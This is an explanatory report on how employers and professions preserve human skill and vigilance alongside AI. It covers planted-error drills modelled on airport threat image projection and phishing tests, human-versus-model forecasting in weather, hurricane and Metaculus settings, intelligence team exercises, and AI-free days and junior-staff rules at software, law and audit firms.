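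A mild first response makes sense because a single result is weak evidence of how well one person catches errors. A doctor who sends 20 AI-drafted emails a day would see a planted error about once every 50 working days, or four or five times a year. Even someone who catches 80% of errors has a two-in-three chance of missing at least one of five. The drill is much better at measuring a whole department. Two hundred such doctors would produce about 900 results a year, enough to estimate their detection rate to within about three percentage points.

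### Fictional weapons in airport X-rays

Airport security screeners have the same difficulty as people who check a very reliable AI, because what they are looking for almost never appears. People searching for something rare get used to answering "no" and miss more of the real cases. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes in detail. The system adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. It records whether the screener spots the item and gives feedback, which the job otherwise hardly ever provides.

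Screeners at the European airport in the study detected 88% of the fictional items, and earlier studies elsewhere reported rates of about 80% to 90%. At many airports under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum rate must take extra training and pass an image test before they resume screening. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) sets a secret monthly target and retrains screeners who miss it.

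These scores are useful for comparing screeners, since those who do well on the fictional items also tend to do well in a separate certification test. They are less reliable for estimating how many real weapons screeners would find. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of the altered images, and the screeners judged 34% of them unrealistic. In some, the weapon appeared to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, it lay in plain view, where no attacker would leave it. Screeners judged 65% of the images unrealistic when the system had added the weapon to loose items in a tray, but only 8% when the image showed a bag. Unrealistic images are probably easier to spot, so the 88% is likely too high for real threats.

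The detection rate also doesn't count false alarms, so a screener who stopped every bag would score 100%. Tests that use planted AI errors therefore need to measure how often people reject good AI advice as well.

Such a system needs steady upkeep. *Aviation Security* (2016), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, found that nearly 14% of American airports had submitted no results from the fictional images in fiscal year 2013. One reason was that new X-ray machines were incompatible with the software, so officials had turned the feature off for an extended period. An employer who replaces its AI model every few months could easily have the same problem with its drills.

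After the audit, the TSA analysed several months of results. According to GAO, the TSA concluded in 2017 that the images kept screeners vigilant but that the results were of little use for designing training. This was the TSA's own judgement, and GAO describes no comparison with screeners who worked without the fictional images.

### Fake phishing emails at a hospital

Hunter and colleagues take phishing tests as their closest model for reliance drills. Many employers send their staff harmless imitations of phishing emails, and anyone who clicks the link sees a page of advice. Hunter and colleagues expect specialist firms to sell reliance drills in the same way, to organizations that want cheaper insurance or must show regulators that they test for over-reliance.

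The best evidence on these exercises is discouraging. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed a randomized trial at UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system. In 2023, 19,789 employees got one fake phishing email a month for eight months. Those who clicked saw one of four kinds of training page or, in the comparison group, an error message that didn't mention phishing.

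Employees in the training groups failed only 1.7 percentage points less often than those in the comparison group. The choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of people clicked on a request to reset their Outlook password, while 31% clicked on a message about vacation policy. About 10% of staff failed in the first month, and by the eighth month 56% had failed at least once. Many of those who eventually clicked had therefore passed several earlier tests without receiving any training, which was shown only to people who failed.

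People also paid little attention to the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of failing later, though they may have been more careful to begin with. Among those who got a plain page of advice, the odds of failing rose with each session completed. The hospital's compulsory annual security course made no visible difference, since people who had just taken it failed about as often as those who had taken it a year earlier. Ho and colleagues cite a study at another organization in which an email warning of consequences for future failures worked as well as the training, so most of the benefit may have come from being reminded.

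This is a warning for reliance drills, because the first response Hunter and colleagues propose is also a short message after a mistake. Doctors might take such a message more seriously because it concerns their own patients, whereas Ho and colleagues think most employees consider computer security secondary. But nobody has tested whether that makes a difference.

The trial also shows how easily an employer could misread its results. If a hospital plants subtle errors in spring and obvious ones in autumn, its staff will appear to improve. The hospital can avoid this by using errors of similar difficulty in both periods, or by giving different people the same errors in a different order, as UC San Diego Health did with its emails. To find out whether the drills help, it also needs a comparison group that doesn't get them.

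### Deceiving staff

Surprise withdrawal and planted errors both withhold information from employees, and planted errors also give them false information. Ho and colleagues cite interviews in which staff who had been through phishing exercises welcomed the chance to learn and test themselves. They also cite studies that found staff felt stressed, weary of warnings and less confident in their ability to cope.

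UC San Diego Health told its employees that it ran phishing exercises, but not when, and assured them that the results would not affect their employment. Its only debrief was the training page. Hunter and colleagues propose a debrief after every drill and want investigators to monitor morale. In the earlier draft, they accept that some doctors may find the drills unwarranted and reject the findings, and they suggest explaining why the drills belong in a good safety culture.

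Telling people in advance that drills will happen removes much of the deception and does little damage to the test, as long as the timing stays secret. Deciding what to do with the results is harder. A hospital that disciplines people for missing a planted error gives them a reason to reject everything the AI suggests, or to use a private chatbot that the hospital can't monitor. Airports take screeners off duty after poor results, but they judge each screener on many images. Doing the same to a doctor based on four or five emails a year would be unfair.

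### Distrust and false alarms

Someone who distrusts the AI completely will pass every reliance drill. This matters because people may already reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment in which members of the public and a group from the US Military Academy at West Point made an identification, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer. Both groups discounted correct advice significantly more often than they followed incorrect advice. The experiment didn't cover problems that people miss because the AI hasn't flagged them.

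Suppose doctors review 1,000 AI-drafted emails, of which 10 contain real errors. Before the drills, they catch 6 of the errors and needlessly rewrite 20 good drafts. After the drills, they catch 8 and needlessly rewrite 50. Catching two more errors is probably worth 30 more unnecessary rewrites if the errors are dangerous. In diagnosis, the same change could be harmful, because a doctor who wrongly rejects the AI's advice may miss a disease that the AI had found.

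Hunter and colleagues recognize this risk. In their debrief, they would explain that AI makes mistakes but can also find illnesses that doctors overlook, and they call for a measure that captures both kinds of error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly lists helping people form accurate expectations of a system as one possible remedy for automation bias.

Frequent planted errors make it harder for staff to judge how reliable the AI is. If an AI makes a serious mistake in one case in a thousand and the employer plants errors at the same rate, the AI looks twice as bad as it is. If the employer plants an error in one case in fifty, the AI looks about 21 times as bad. Yet airports add fictional weapons to X-ray images of bags partly because frequent targets keep screeners searching. Employers who want the same effect should regularly tell staff which errors were planted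 and how often the AI is really wrong.

### Protecting real cases

Adding a fictional weapon to the image of a harmless bag is safe because no weapon gets onto the aircraft if the screener misses it. But planting an error in sound medical advice creates a real danger, and if the doctor misses the error, only the employer's safeguards protect the patient.

Blocking the email is a good safeguard, but it works only if the system can stop the doctor's decision before it takes effect. That may not be possible when a surgeon acts on advice during an operation. Drills for such cases should be run in a simulator, as Hunter and colleagues' rule about irreversible decisions implies.

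Withdrawing the AI without warning adds no false information, but patients lose whatever benefit the AI brings. Ong and colleagues don't say how to protect them, apart from recommending simulation for the related exercises on AI failure. For work on stored images or documents, a hospital could switch to parallel work without warning. The doctor would still work without the AI's help, but the hospital would compare the doctor's answer with the AI's before anyone acts. This wouldn't show how the department copes with a real outage, when there is no AI answer to fall back on.

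### Drills that people learn to recognize

Staff who can tell a drill from real work may do well on the drill without getting better at the work. Some airport screeners recognize the fictional images by their flaws, and Riz à Porta and colleagues worry that screeners might look for these flaws instead of weapons. They suggest putting more of the fictional weapons in bags, where they look more realistic, but keeping some in trays so that screeners keep checking trays too. Another option is to prepare complete images in advance and discard the poor ones, though this works only where screeners can't see the real bag.

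Secrecy can also fail because people talk or recognize the testers. In a separate TSA programme, people recruited by local officials carried prohibited items through checkpoints. When a contractor ran the same kind of test at 40 airports in 2015, screeners did worse than they had in the local tests. GAO reports that officials suspected the local tests had not stayed secret, and one small airport had trouble finding testers its screeners wouldn't recognize.

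Planted AI errors could themselves reveal a drill. The hidden instruction that Hunter and colleagues used asked for a "very short explanation", so a doctor who usually gets longer ones might become suspicious. A model instructed to make a mistake may also make a different kind of mistake from those it makes without such an instruction. An employer could reduce both problems by reusing real errors that its AI has made on past cases. It could also copy the TSA, which may retire images that nearly everyone spots and re-examine those that people often miss. Asking staff to report suspected drills, as some forensic laboratories do with mock cases, would show how often staff recognize them.

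### Trials that have yet to happen

Researchers have planted errors in AI advice in experiments, including the mammography studies, but those experiments didn't test a programme of drills at work. Hunter and colleagues outline a first trial with at least 150 medical students, who would answer 50 to 100 difficult multiple-choice questions in an hour. One group would work alone, another would have AI help, and a third would have the same help with one or two planted errors, followed by feedback. Questions with planted errors wouldn't count towards the score.

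The researchers would look for questions that the students working alone answered better than those with AI, and check whether the drill narrowed that gap. If the students who had the drill scored lower overall than the others with AI, they had probably become too suspicious. An optional fourth group would see the planted errors but get no feedback, to help show whether the feedback matters.

An hour-long experiment with students would be a cheap way to find out whether drills have any immediate effect, but it would be too short to show whether the effect lasts. The students would also be volunteers with little else to do. Ho and colleagues suggest that phishing training looks better in laboratories because volunteers there spend minutes on material that busy employees close at once. A workplace trial could randomly assign some departments to drills, then measure how many of the AI's real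 errors each department caught over the following year and how much good advice each department rejected.

Ong and colleagues don't outline a trial of surprise breaks from AI. A hospital could start by giving doctors comparable sets of past cases to work through without AI, some with a week's notice and some with none. If the doctors did equally well on both, the hospital could announce its AI-off sessions in advance.

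## Forecasting: people and models answering the same question

Employers plant errors in an AI's advice partly because they often can't tell when the advice is really wrong. Forecasting is well suited to parallel work because forecasters usually learn the outcome soon. If a person and a model each give a probability of rain tomorrow, everyone knows by tomorrow night whether it rained, whereas a radiologist may not hear about a missed cancer for years. Weather forecasters have worked beside automated forecasts for about half a century, although they normally see the computer's answer before they give their own.

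### How to score a forecast

A forecast of a 70% chance of rain can't be right or wrong on a single day, so judging a forecaster takes many days. For yes-or-no events, meteorologists commonly use the Brier score. They count the outcome as 1 if it rained and 0 if it didn't, square the difference between that number and the forecast probability, and average the results. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

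Suppose it rains on seven days out of ten, and a model gives a 70% chance every day. The model scores 0.09 on each wet day and 0.49 on each dry day, for an average of 0.21. A forecaster says 90% on five of the days, and it rains on all five. The forecaster says 50% on the other five, and it rains on two. The forecaster averages 0.13, a 38% improvement on the model, by distinguishing the nearly certain days from the doubtful ones.

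The Brier score also rewards honest forecasts. A forecaster who thinks the chance is 70% can expect to score 0.21 by saying so, but a worse 0.25 by saying 90% to sound more decisive.

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, compares two forecasters with a logarithmic score, which penalizes misplaced confidence more heavily. Each side's score is 100 × ln(p/q), where p is the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred and q is the probability the other side gave. If the human forecaster says there is a 90% chance of rain and the model says 70%, the human gains 100 × ln(0.9/0.7), or about 25 points, when it rains and loses 100 × ln(0.3/0.1), or about 110 points, when it stays dry.

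### "Meteorological cancer"

By the mid-1970s, forecasters at the US National Weather Service had automated guidance for much of their work. Computer models predicted the state of the atmosphere, and a statistical system called Model Output Statistics (MOS) turned the results into local forecasts, such as the chance of rain in a particular city.

Leonard Snellman, chief of scientific services for the Weather Service's western region, credited automation with a tremendous improvement in forecasts. But in *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance* (1977), he warned that a forecaster could now come to work, accept the guidance, put it into words and go home without using any knowledge of meteorology. He called this "meteorological cancer" because it was growing slowly. He thought the incentives encouraged it, since forecasters who departed from the guidance usually got criticism when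 wrong but seldom got praise when right.

Some managers wanted people to focus on the first few hours of the forecast and leave the rest to the machine. Snellman objected that forecasters who merely accepted guidance until a critical situation arose would be like athletes who played big games without ever practising.

Snellman's evidence that forecasts had already suffered was weak. National forecast charts had stopped improving after 1969, and Chicago's forecasts had got slightly worse for six years before recovering. But the national guidance had also stopped improving significantly, and better MOS forecasts could explain Chicago's recovery. Snellman admitted that he needed more information.

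The remedy he described began in December 1975, when the western region started calculating how much each office's rain probabilities improved on those from MOS, measured by the Brier score. The region ranked the offices and sent them the results every week. Measuring each office against the guidance for its own area made it reasonable to compare offices in wet places with those in dry ones.

That winter, the region's forecasters issued their best rain forecasts yet. Their lead over MOS had been narrowing, but it widened, and beyond the first forecast period it was greater than ever. If the rankings caused the improvement, the forecasters had probably kept their skill without fully using it, since one winter is too short to relearn meteorology. They began using that skill more fully without anyone switching off the guidance. However, this was a single winter, and Snellman didn't compare the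 region with one that had no rankings.

The region also checked forecasts for airports. When the cloud base was below 1,000 feet, MOS had forecast it correctly 11% of the time and people 28% of the time. When visibility was below three miles, MOS had been right 13% of the time and people about a third of the time. Yet the two sets of forecasts scored about equally under the Weather Service's standard method. Snellman thought the human forecasts were better for practical purposes, because low cloud and poor visibility matter most to aircraft. His percentages don't count false alarms, so they don't prove that the human forecasts were better, but they are a good reason to score rare, dangerous cases separately.

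As computer guidance got better, forecasters had fewer chances to improve on it. *The Possible Future Role of Humans in Weather Forecasting*, an essay from the US National Severe Storms Laboratory, notes that a forecaster makes 730 forecasts of daily high and low temperatures for one place in a year. It estimates that people can add value to at most two of these a week and make a big difference to perhaps 14 a year. It calls adjusting Model Output Statistics (MOS) forecasts by a degree or two a waste of time.

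This advice is sensible for producing temperature forecasts, but following it gives forecasters little practice at overruling the computer. They still have to recognize the 14 occasions, which means looking closely at the weather on the other days too.

### Drawing weather maps by hand

Snellman quoted a letter from J. S. Sawyer, a retired British meteorologist, who regretted that forecasters no longer met each day to discuss the weather map. Sawyer wondered whether they still gained the same insight into how the atmosphere worked. The long debate over drawing the maps by hand stems from a similar worry. Forecasters who draw them mark the current fronts, pressure lines and areas of moist air before considering what will happen next.

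Computers can now draw these maps in seconds. According to Uccellini (1992), budget cuts in 1989 hastened the US National Meteorological Center's decision to replace hand-drawn pressure lines over the United States and Canada with automated ones. Criticism of its maps increased, and the center held a workshop on the problem in 1991. The critics were worried about the quality of the maps, not the skill of the people who had drawn them.

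Supporters of hand analysis now stress its benefit to the forecaster. Forecasters at the US Storm Prediction Center draw by hand on printed maps many times a day, because the center believes there is no better way to make them take the time to understand the current weather. *Subjective Analysis*, a University of Oklahoma lecture for meteorology students, repeats this argument.

In *Hand Analysis in a Digital Age*, Boustead, Wells and colleagues (2020) accept that drawing a weather map by hand takes much longer than glancing at a computer's map. They cite research suggesting that people better understand and remember what they draw, and argue that forecasters who only glance at a map may have to return to it several times. Drawing also lets forecasters check whether a model started from a wrong picture of the current weather. Boustead and colleagues find drawing especially useful for small-scale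 weather, where a model may miss a subtle feature that is about to produce a dangerous storm.

Hand analysis shows how to fit unassisted work into an ordinary shift. The task is small and regular, it uses real data, and the result helps with that day's forecast. It gives forecasters practice in working out what the weather is doing now, but much less in predicting the weather three days ahead, which they leave largely to the models.

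The case for drawing weather maps by hand rests on forecasters' experience and on research about memory. A weather office could test the practice better by choosing at random which shifts draw maps and comparing the accuracy of forecasts from shifts that did and didn't.

### Hurricane forecasters and an AI that beats them

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) publishes official forecasts of storms' tracks and strength. Its forecasters have long relied on blends of the best physics-based models, corrected for each model's usual errors. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that in the 2025 season AI models predicted storms' tracks better than these blends did, and also beat the official forecast at nearly every range.

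AI kept its lead in 2026. Michael Lowry, Local 10's hurricane specialist, describes results for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to September 6 in *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). Google DeepMind's model predicted storm tracks better than the official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the NHC, compiled the figures.

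Forecasters who can see the best model don't simply copy it. One reason is that nobody knows in advance which model will be best for a particular storm, though this reason is weaker now that the same model has led for two seasons. Another is that the NHC deliberately gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady. A model may shift a storm's predicted path back and forth every six or twelve hours, but officials can't keep ordering and cancelling an evacuation. Forecasters therefore wait to see whether a change is part of a trend before they make a large adjustment.

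For Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors overall, but its early forecasts jumped around while the official track moved gradually east. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. Average errors don't show this advantage, so a fair comparison should also measure how much each forecast changes from one update to the next.

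People may also be able to help predict the strength of storms, where DeepMind's model has only matched the official forecast. An adaptive blend of models did better than both. Lowry adds that the European weather centre's AI model had predicted strength so poorly that the historical average would have been more accurate. Its developers introduced a correction in August but had not yet extended it to the sets of forecasts that professionals prefer.

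The hurricane forecasters' daily work therefore gives them practice in comparing models, recognizing their weaknesses and deciding when to change a public warning, but little practice in predicting a track without a model. The official error figures can't show whether they could still do that, because they saw the models' guidance before making their forecasts. They may seldom need to, since if one model failed, they would normally still have several others.

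Snellman's measure, improvement on guidance, doesn't solve this problem. Suppose forecasters keep a Brier score of 0.15 while the guidance improves from 0.20 to 0.15. Their improvement on the guidance falls from 25% to zero, although they forecast as well as before. If they instead copy guidance that keeps getting better, their scores will improve while their skill declines.

A weather service could get a clearer answer by asking forecasters to record a forecast from observations alone before they open the guidance, much as doctors can with a diagnosis. Comparing their final forecast with the guidance would separately show what they add to it. This would be practical for rain forecasts, which can be checked every day, but hurricanes are few and last only days. Hurricane forecasters could practise on past storms instead, provided they didn't remember the tracks.

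### Professional forecasters and bots at Metaculus

In Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments, AI programs called bots and a team of ten professional forecasters, or Pros, separately answer the same questions about politics, business, science and other subjects. Typical questions in spring 2026 were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March.

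Metaculus chose the Pros for their records on earlier questions and for explaining their reasoning clearly. In spring, 173 bots took part in a qualifying round, and the ten with the highest total scores on questions the Pros didn't receive became the bot team. Using the shared questions to choose the team would have favoured bots that were lucky on them. The comparison covered 99 questions, which Metaculus drew at random from the bots' list, with some limits to spread out the schedule.

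The Pros had three days for each question, and the bots answered during the last hour and a half. Neither side could see the other's forecasts. The Pros could see one another's forecasts and discuss the question, so their ten answers weren't independent. For yes-or-no questions, Metaculus took each team's median probability when the question closed and compared the two medians using the logarithmic score.

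Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports the latest near-tie and the earlier scores. A negative number means that the Pros did better.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score per question | Statistically significant win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
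| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots would trail by roughly 20 points if they gave a 49% chance to something that happened and the Pros gave it 60%. By summer 2026, the gap was equivalent to the bots giving 59.8% and the Pros 60%. The significance test implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so one side could still be a few points better than the other.

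An average score can also obscure how often each side wins and by how much. In spring, the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots' wins were often larger. The result depends on which bots the Pros face. In summer, a team of all 274 bots lost to the Pros by about 12 points.

Individual Pros have lost ground too. All ten beat every bot in the second quarter of 2025, but only four did in summer 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* also reports that AI has probably caught up with people who have exceptional forecasting records.

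The Metaculus tournaments compare the accuracy of a selected group of people with that of a selected group of bots. Metaculus didn't design them to maintain anyone's skill, and the scores can't show whether the Pros' skill has changed, because the gap could close if the bots improve or if the people get worse. Improvement in the bots is the obvious explanation here, since they were using much better models by 2026.

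In its analysis of the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus notes that the Pros had access to AI tools that could speed up their research, so their forecasting wasn't unassisted either. It suggests that the Pros might have improved through practice as a team, which would help explain why the gap between them and the bots had widened. The Pros it asked said that working together and borrowing one another's methods had helped more than the AI tools. But Metaculus had also introduced types of question that were difficult for the bots, so the wider gap isn't good evidence that the Pros improved through practice.

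An employer could borrow the tournament's design with a few changes. Analysts would work alone and without AI, and the employer would record each analyst's Brier score and the gap between that analyst and the AI. Even with 99 questions in spring, the tournament's margin of error was nearly four points either way, so a department that asks 20 questions a year would need a long time to detect anything but a large drop in performance.

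### Competing teams in intelligence analysis

Intelligence analysts make forecasts too, but many of their questions are harder to score. An analyst can later check whether a country tested a missile by June, but may never learn what its leaders intended. For such questions, agencies have sometimes given two teams the same evidence and compared their conclusions.

The best-known case is the Team B exercise of 1976. Critics had accused the CIA of underestimating the Soviet Union, and a board of presidential advisers pressed for an outside review. George H. W. Bush, then director of central intelligence, let three teams of outside experts use the secret evidence behind the official estimate of Soviet nuclear forces. Two teams studied air defences and missile accuracy. The third, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet strategic objectives and became known as Team B.

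Team B argued that official analysts had focused too much on counting weapons and had wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. It concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking superiority and might expect to win such a war. Its defenders considered this a useful challenge to an official view that had become too comfortable.

Critics objected mainly to how the team was selected. The organizers had deliberately chosen people who took a gloomier view of the Soviet threat than the official estimates did, so the team's gloomier conclusion was predictable. The Senate's intelligence committee later criticized the narrow range of views on the team and the leaks that had made the exercise a political issue. When the two sides met, relatively junior CIA analysts had to argue with senior figures such as Paul Nitze, a former deputy defence secretary, so the debate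 was not a neutral test of whose reasoning was better.

Team B also treated missing evidence as a reason for alarm. When it found no sign that the Soviet Union had a new means of detecting submarines, it suggested that such a system might exist undetected. In one of its more specific forecasts, it said the Soviet Union might have built about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, more than twice the actual number.

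Parallel work requires more independence than Team B had. It had access to the CIA's earlier estimates and spent much of its report attacking them, so it was more an opponent than an independent second reader. The organizers had also chosen Team B to disagree with the CIA, so the disagreement between the teams couldn't show how often either was right.

A later technique, Team A/Team B, makes the argument more orderly. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009), a guide to structured analytic methods, recommends it when analysts hold strong competing views. Each team collects the evidence for its position, states its main assumptions, identifies missing information that would support its case and explains its reasoning. The teams then present their arguments and respond to each other, ideally before an independent group of colleagues. Managers can also assign analysts to defend the view they reject,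 which may help them notice their own assumptions.

A debate between two teams gives people practice in building and attacking an argument, and it works even when nobody will ever learn the answer. But a team that has to defend a position doesn't practise deciding what to believe. Replacing one team with an AI would make this problem worse, because a language model can argue persuasively for whichever side it is given. The debate might sharpen the human team's argument, but the result would be poor evidence of the team's judgement.

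An agency that wanted to test judgement could model the exercise more on Metaculus than on Team B. A human team and an AI would work separately from the same original documents, with no position to defend, and each would give probabilities and reasons. The agency would include some questions whose answers will be known within months, and score both sides on them. For questions about intentions, colleagues could judge the two written arguments without knowing which came from the AI, though the more convincing argument might still be wrong.

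## Software teams and professional firms: AI-free days and staff rotation

A day of programming or legal work is harder to score than a rain forecast. Even so, some software companies and professional firms have begun to set aside time for work without AI, from a monthly session to the first three years of a career. A few have asked staff what they thought of it, but none of those described here has published a test of whether it preserved skills.

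### AI-free days for programmers

No AI Fridays is a campaign that asks software teams to switch off their AI assistants for one day a week. Programmers write code, read documentation and think through problems themselves. The organizer rules out even a quick look at a chatbot but allows AI tools that review finished code, because programmers can learn from criticism of something they wrote by hand.

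The drawback of that exception is that programmers get less practice at finding mistakes if an AI reviewer finds them. This skill was the weak point of the AI-assisted engineers in Anthropic's trial. A team could avoid the problem by having a colleague read the code before anyone turns on the AI reviewer.

The campaign's website lists only one adopter, HTMX, an open-source tool for building web pages. The organizer, who claims the title of HTMX's chief executive, imposed the rule there. The site doesn't give the number of people involved or any results, so this self-reported adoption doesn't count as a documented pilot. The organizer mainly argues to employers that if AI makes programmers so much more productive, they can do without it one day a week to limit the harm it does.

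No Sloptober (2026) challenged individuals to give up language-model tools for all of October, at home and at work. It was stricter than No AI Fridays because it also ruled out AI code review. The organizer accepted that some employers require staff to use AI, and told participants to adjust the rules if their jobs depended on it.

The organizer also suggested persuading a manager by proposing a trial of reduced AI use and measuring the team's speed, cost and rate of incidents. These figures would help the manager decide if using less AI is practical. They wouldn't show whether the programmers had become better at working without it, since a team can slow down for a month however much or little its members relearn.

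### A two-day experiment at Atlassian

The software company Atlassian says it has tried a short version. Its *AI Play/Pause Days* gives instructions for teams of 3 to 15 people. On one day, everyone uses AI for as much of their normal work as they can, such as drafting, summarizing and preparing for meetings. The next day, they do similar work without it. They write down their impressions after each day, then spend about 15 minutes together choosing one to three habits to keep.

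The rules for the day without AI are fairly loose. Ordinary automation stays on, as do AI features that staff can't easily disable. People may also use AI if avoiding it would block necessary work. The organizers ask participants to note any slips because they consider them useful information.

Atlassian's research group ran the experiment with about 120 people. On the day without AI, more than 80% felt an urge to ask it something, and nearly a quarter reached for it without thinking. Afterwards, 92% felt more confident about when not to use AI. On the day with AI, people found their most important work easier and felt less stress, but nearly half of the written reflections mentioned the effort of checking and correcting the AI's output.

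This pilot only tested a way to discuss AI use. Nobody scored the work, and people who feel more confident about when to avoid AI may still choose badly. Everyone had the AI day first, so the order might explain some of the differences. Atlassian also sells AI tools and recommends one of them for the exercise.

A team could learn more from the same two days by giving everyone comparable tasks on each day, with half the group using AI on the first day and half on the second. Someone outside the team would grade the results without knowing which were done with AI. This would show how much worse people currently do without AI. To find out whether the gap is growing, the team would have to repeat the exercise, which Atlassian suggests doing monthly or quarterly.

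### Practice at ServiceNow and Anthropic

ServiceNow, another business software company, calls its approach a "mind gym". In *ServiceNow’s ‘mind gym’ gives employees a workout in critical thinking*, Dunham (2026) interviews Jayney Howson, the company's chief learning officer. Howson argues that people naturally take the easiest route, so employers have to put up barriers that make staff think, especially early in their careers.

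Howson describes the mind gym as a concept rather than a product. The company puts it into practice on its learning platform, where some lessons are five-minute rapid-recall exercises. Managers can also rehearse a performance conversation with an AI version of the employee. They spent more than 1,500 hours on these rehearsals in one quarter, and about 93% came back for another.

In these rehearsals, the AI plays the other person, and the manager still has to find the right words. The rehearsals are more like a flight simulator than an AI-off drill, and they could be good practice for the conversation. The hours and the return rate show that managers use them, but not that they handle real conversations better. ServiceNow's *AI makes human potential your biggest growth opportunity* describes mind gyms as structured spaces for practising decisions, problem-solving and judgement. Howson doesn't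 say how much time juniors spend working without AI.

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Respondents estimated that they used the company's AI, Claude, in about 60% of their work. Some said they deliberately practised without it, choosing their own tasks and times. One occasionally did a task by hand despite knowing that Claude could manage it. The study didn't count how many people practised this way or test whether it helped.

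The engineers needed coding skills to supervise Claude but might lose those skills by relying on it, a problem the company calls the "paradox of supervision". One engineer worried less about working alone than about being able to use AI safely. Another said that people who hunt for a fault by hand read a lot of irrelevant code but learn how the system works, and that they miss this when Claude goes straight to the cause.

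Others were unconcerned. One engineer admitted to getting worse at programming but expected the skills to return if needed. That is reasonable for someone who learned to program before AI, since relearning a skill is usually much quicker than learning it the first time. But an engineer reviewing Claude's code needs those skills already in place to notice a mistake.

Anthropic warns that people with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond, and that responses weren't anonymous. The study also predates the much more capable agents of 2026. More than half of those surveyed said they could fully hand over no more than 20% of their work, so they still got plenty of practice on the job.

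If AI-free days are voluntary, they may mostly attract people who would have practised anyway and miss those who most need the practice. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* reports a survey of 403 professional writers. Those who saw AI as a rival reported doing more to maintain their skills, while those who saw it as a collaborator reported higher productivity and satisfaction. Writers who strongly held both views reported high levels of skill maintenance and productivity. The survey relied on people's own accounts at a single point in time, so it can't show that seeing AI as a rival makes anyone practise.

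### Nineteen days in June 2026

The Agile Business Consortium suggests that the 19-day suspension of two of Anthropic's Claude models left some organizations unable to do their own work. If so, the suspension was an unplanned test of working without AI, on a far larger scale than any drill an employer has planned.

The evidence doesn't support this. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), customers would keep access to all its other models, and Digital Watch's *Anthropic forced to disable Fable 5 after US directive* reported the same. Asia Times reported that the company had released the two suspended models only three days earlier. Customers could therefore go back to the Claude model they had used the week before, and they were unlikely to have lost job skills in three days.

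The Agile Business Consortium doesn't name any organization that had to work without AI because of the suspension, and there is no confirmed case of a team doing so. The suspension is still a good reason to plan for losing a supplier.

### What executives told BCG

BCG, a consultancy, studied the views of 70 senior executives and interviewed a dozen other company leaders. Half of the 70 said they were already seeing deskilling in their organizations, and more than 60% expected it to become a serious threat within three to five years. Only one company in ten had a company-wide strategy or specific projects to deal with it, and a third hadn't explicitly discussed it.

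These figures are executives' impressions, and BCG didn't test the executives' staff. Executives who see weaker work from juniors may blame AI for a problem that has other causes. BCG also has a commercial interest in reporting problems that companies might pay it to solve. Its examples are more useful than its percentages because they show what employers are trying.

A large Indian bank holds an AI-free session on the first Friday of every month for all its business and support functions. Staff discuss case studies, do design exercises, review their team's recent work and hear briefings on the industry. An American telecommunications company is introducing a yearly event in which teams have three days to build a working prototype without AI. BCG doesn't report results for either.

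The bank's format is easy to run across many departments because it doesn't depend on anyone's particular job, but for the same reason it may do little for job skills. A credit analyst who spends the session discussing another company's strategy isn't practising how to spot a doubtful loan. The telecommunications company's event is closer to its engineers' real work, but building something new gives little practice in repairing an old system, and the event happens only once a year.

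BCG also reports that some organizations put false or unexpected AI answers into training modules to see how staff respond. This kind of reliance drill avoids the danger of planting errors in live work, but staff are probably expecting a trick in a training module.

### Juniors who work without AI first

For professional firms, training junior staff is a more immediate worry than experienced staff losing their skills. In Axios' *AI threatens Big Law's talent pipeline* (2026), the law professor Nik Guggenberger explains that firms have always used junior work both to bill clients and to train lawyers. If AI does that work, the firm may still serve its clients, but its juniors will have no work to learn from.

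Several firms now restrict how beginners use AI. *Managing Partners Underscore That Training and Oversight Are Critical* (Alexander, 2026) reports what partners from three law firms told a New York State Bar Association meeting in April 2026. BCG describes a similar arrangement at Shell, and ICAEW's *How Deloitte is reshaping its audit training for the AI age* (2026) describes a new programme for trainee auditors in England and Wales.

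| Employer | Who takes part | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Barclay Damon (law) | Lawyers in their first three years | They hand in their own draft or outline before they may use AI |
| Bond, Schoeneck & King (law) | New lawyers | They may not use AI tools while they learn to spot legal issues and draft documents |
| Tully Rinckey (law) | Applicants and new lawyers | Applicants analyse an invented case within 24 hours and certify that they didn't use generative AI; recruits then meet a senior lawyer every day for 6 to 12 months |
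| Shell (energy) | Junior staff | They frame the problem, test assumptions and produce a first analysis alone, then refine it with AI |
| Deloitte (audit) | Graduates starting from September 2026 | They practise both traditional and AI-assisted auditing in first-year simulations |

Barclay Damon's rule provides far more practice than a monthly session because it covers everything a junior lawyer produces for three years. It also lets a supervisor see what the junior can do alone, which matters because AI can make weak work look better than it is. Atlassian's *The Teamwork Lab* reports an experiment in which reviewers were 22% less likely to catch flaws in drafts that AI had polished.

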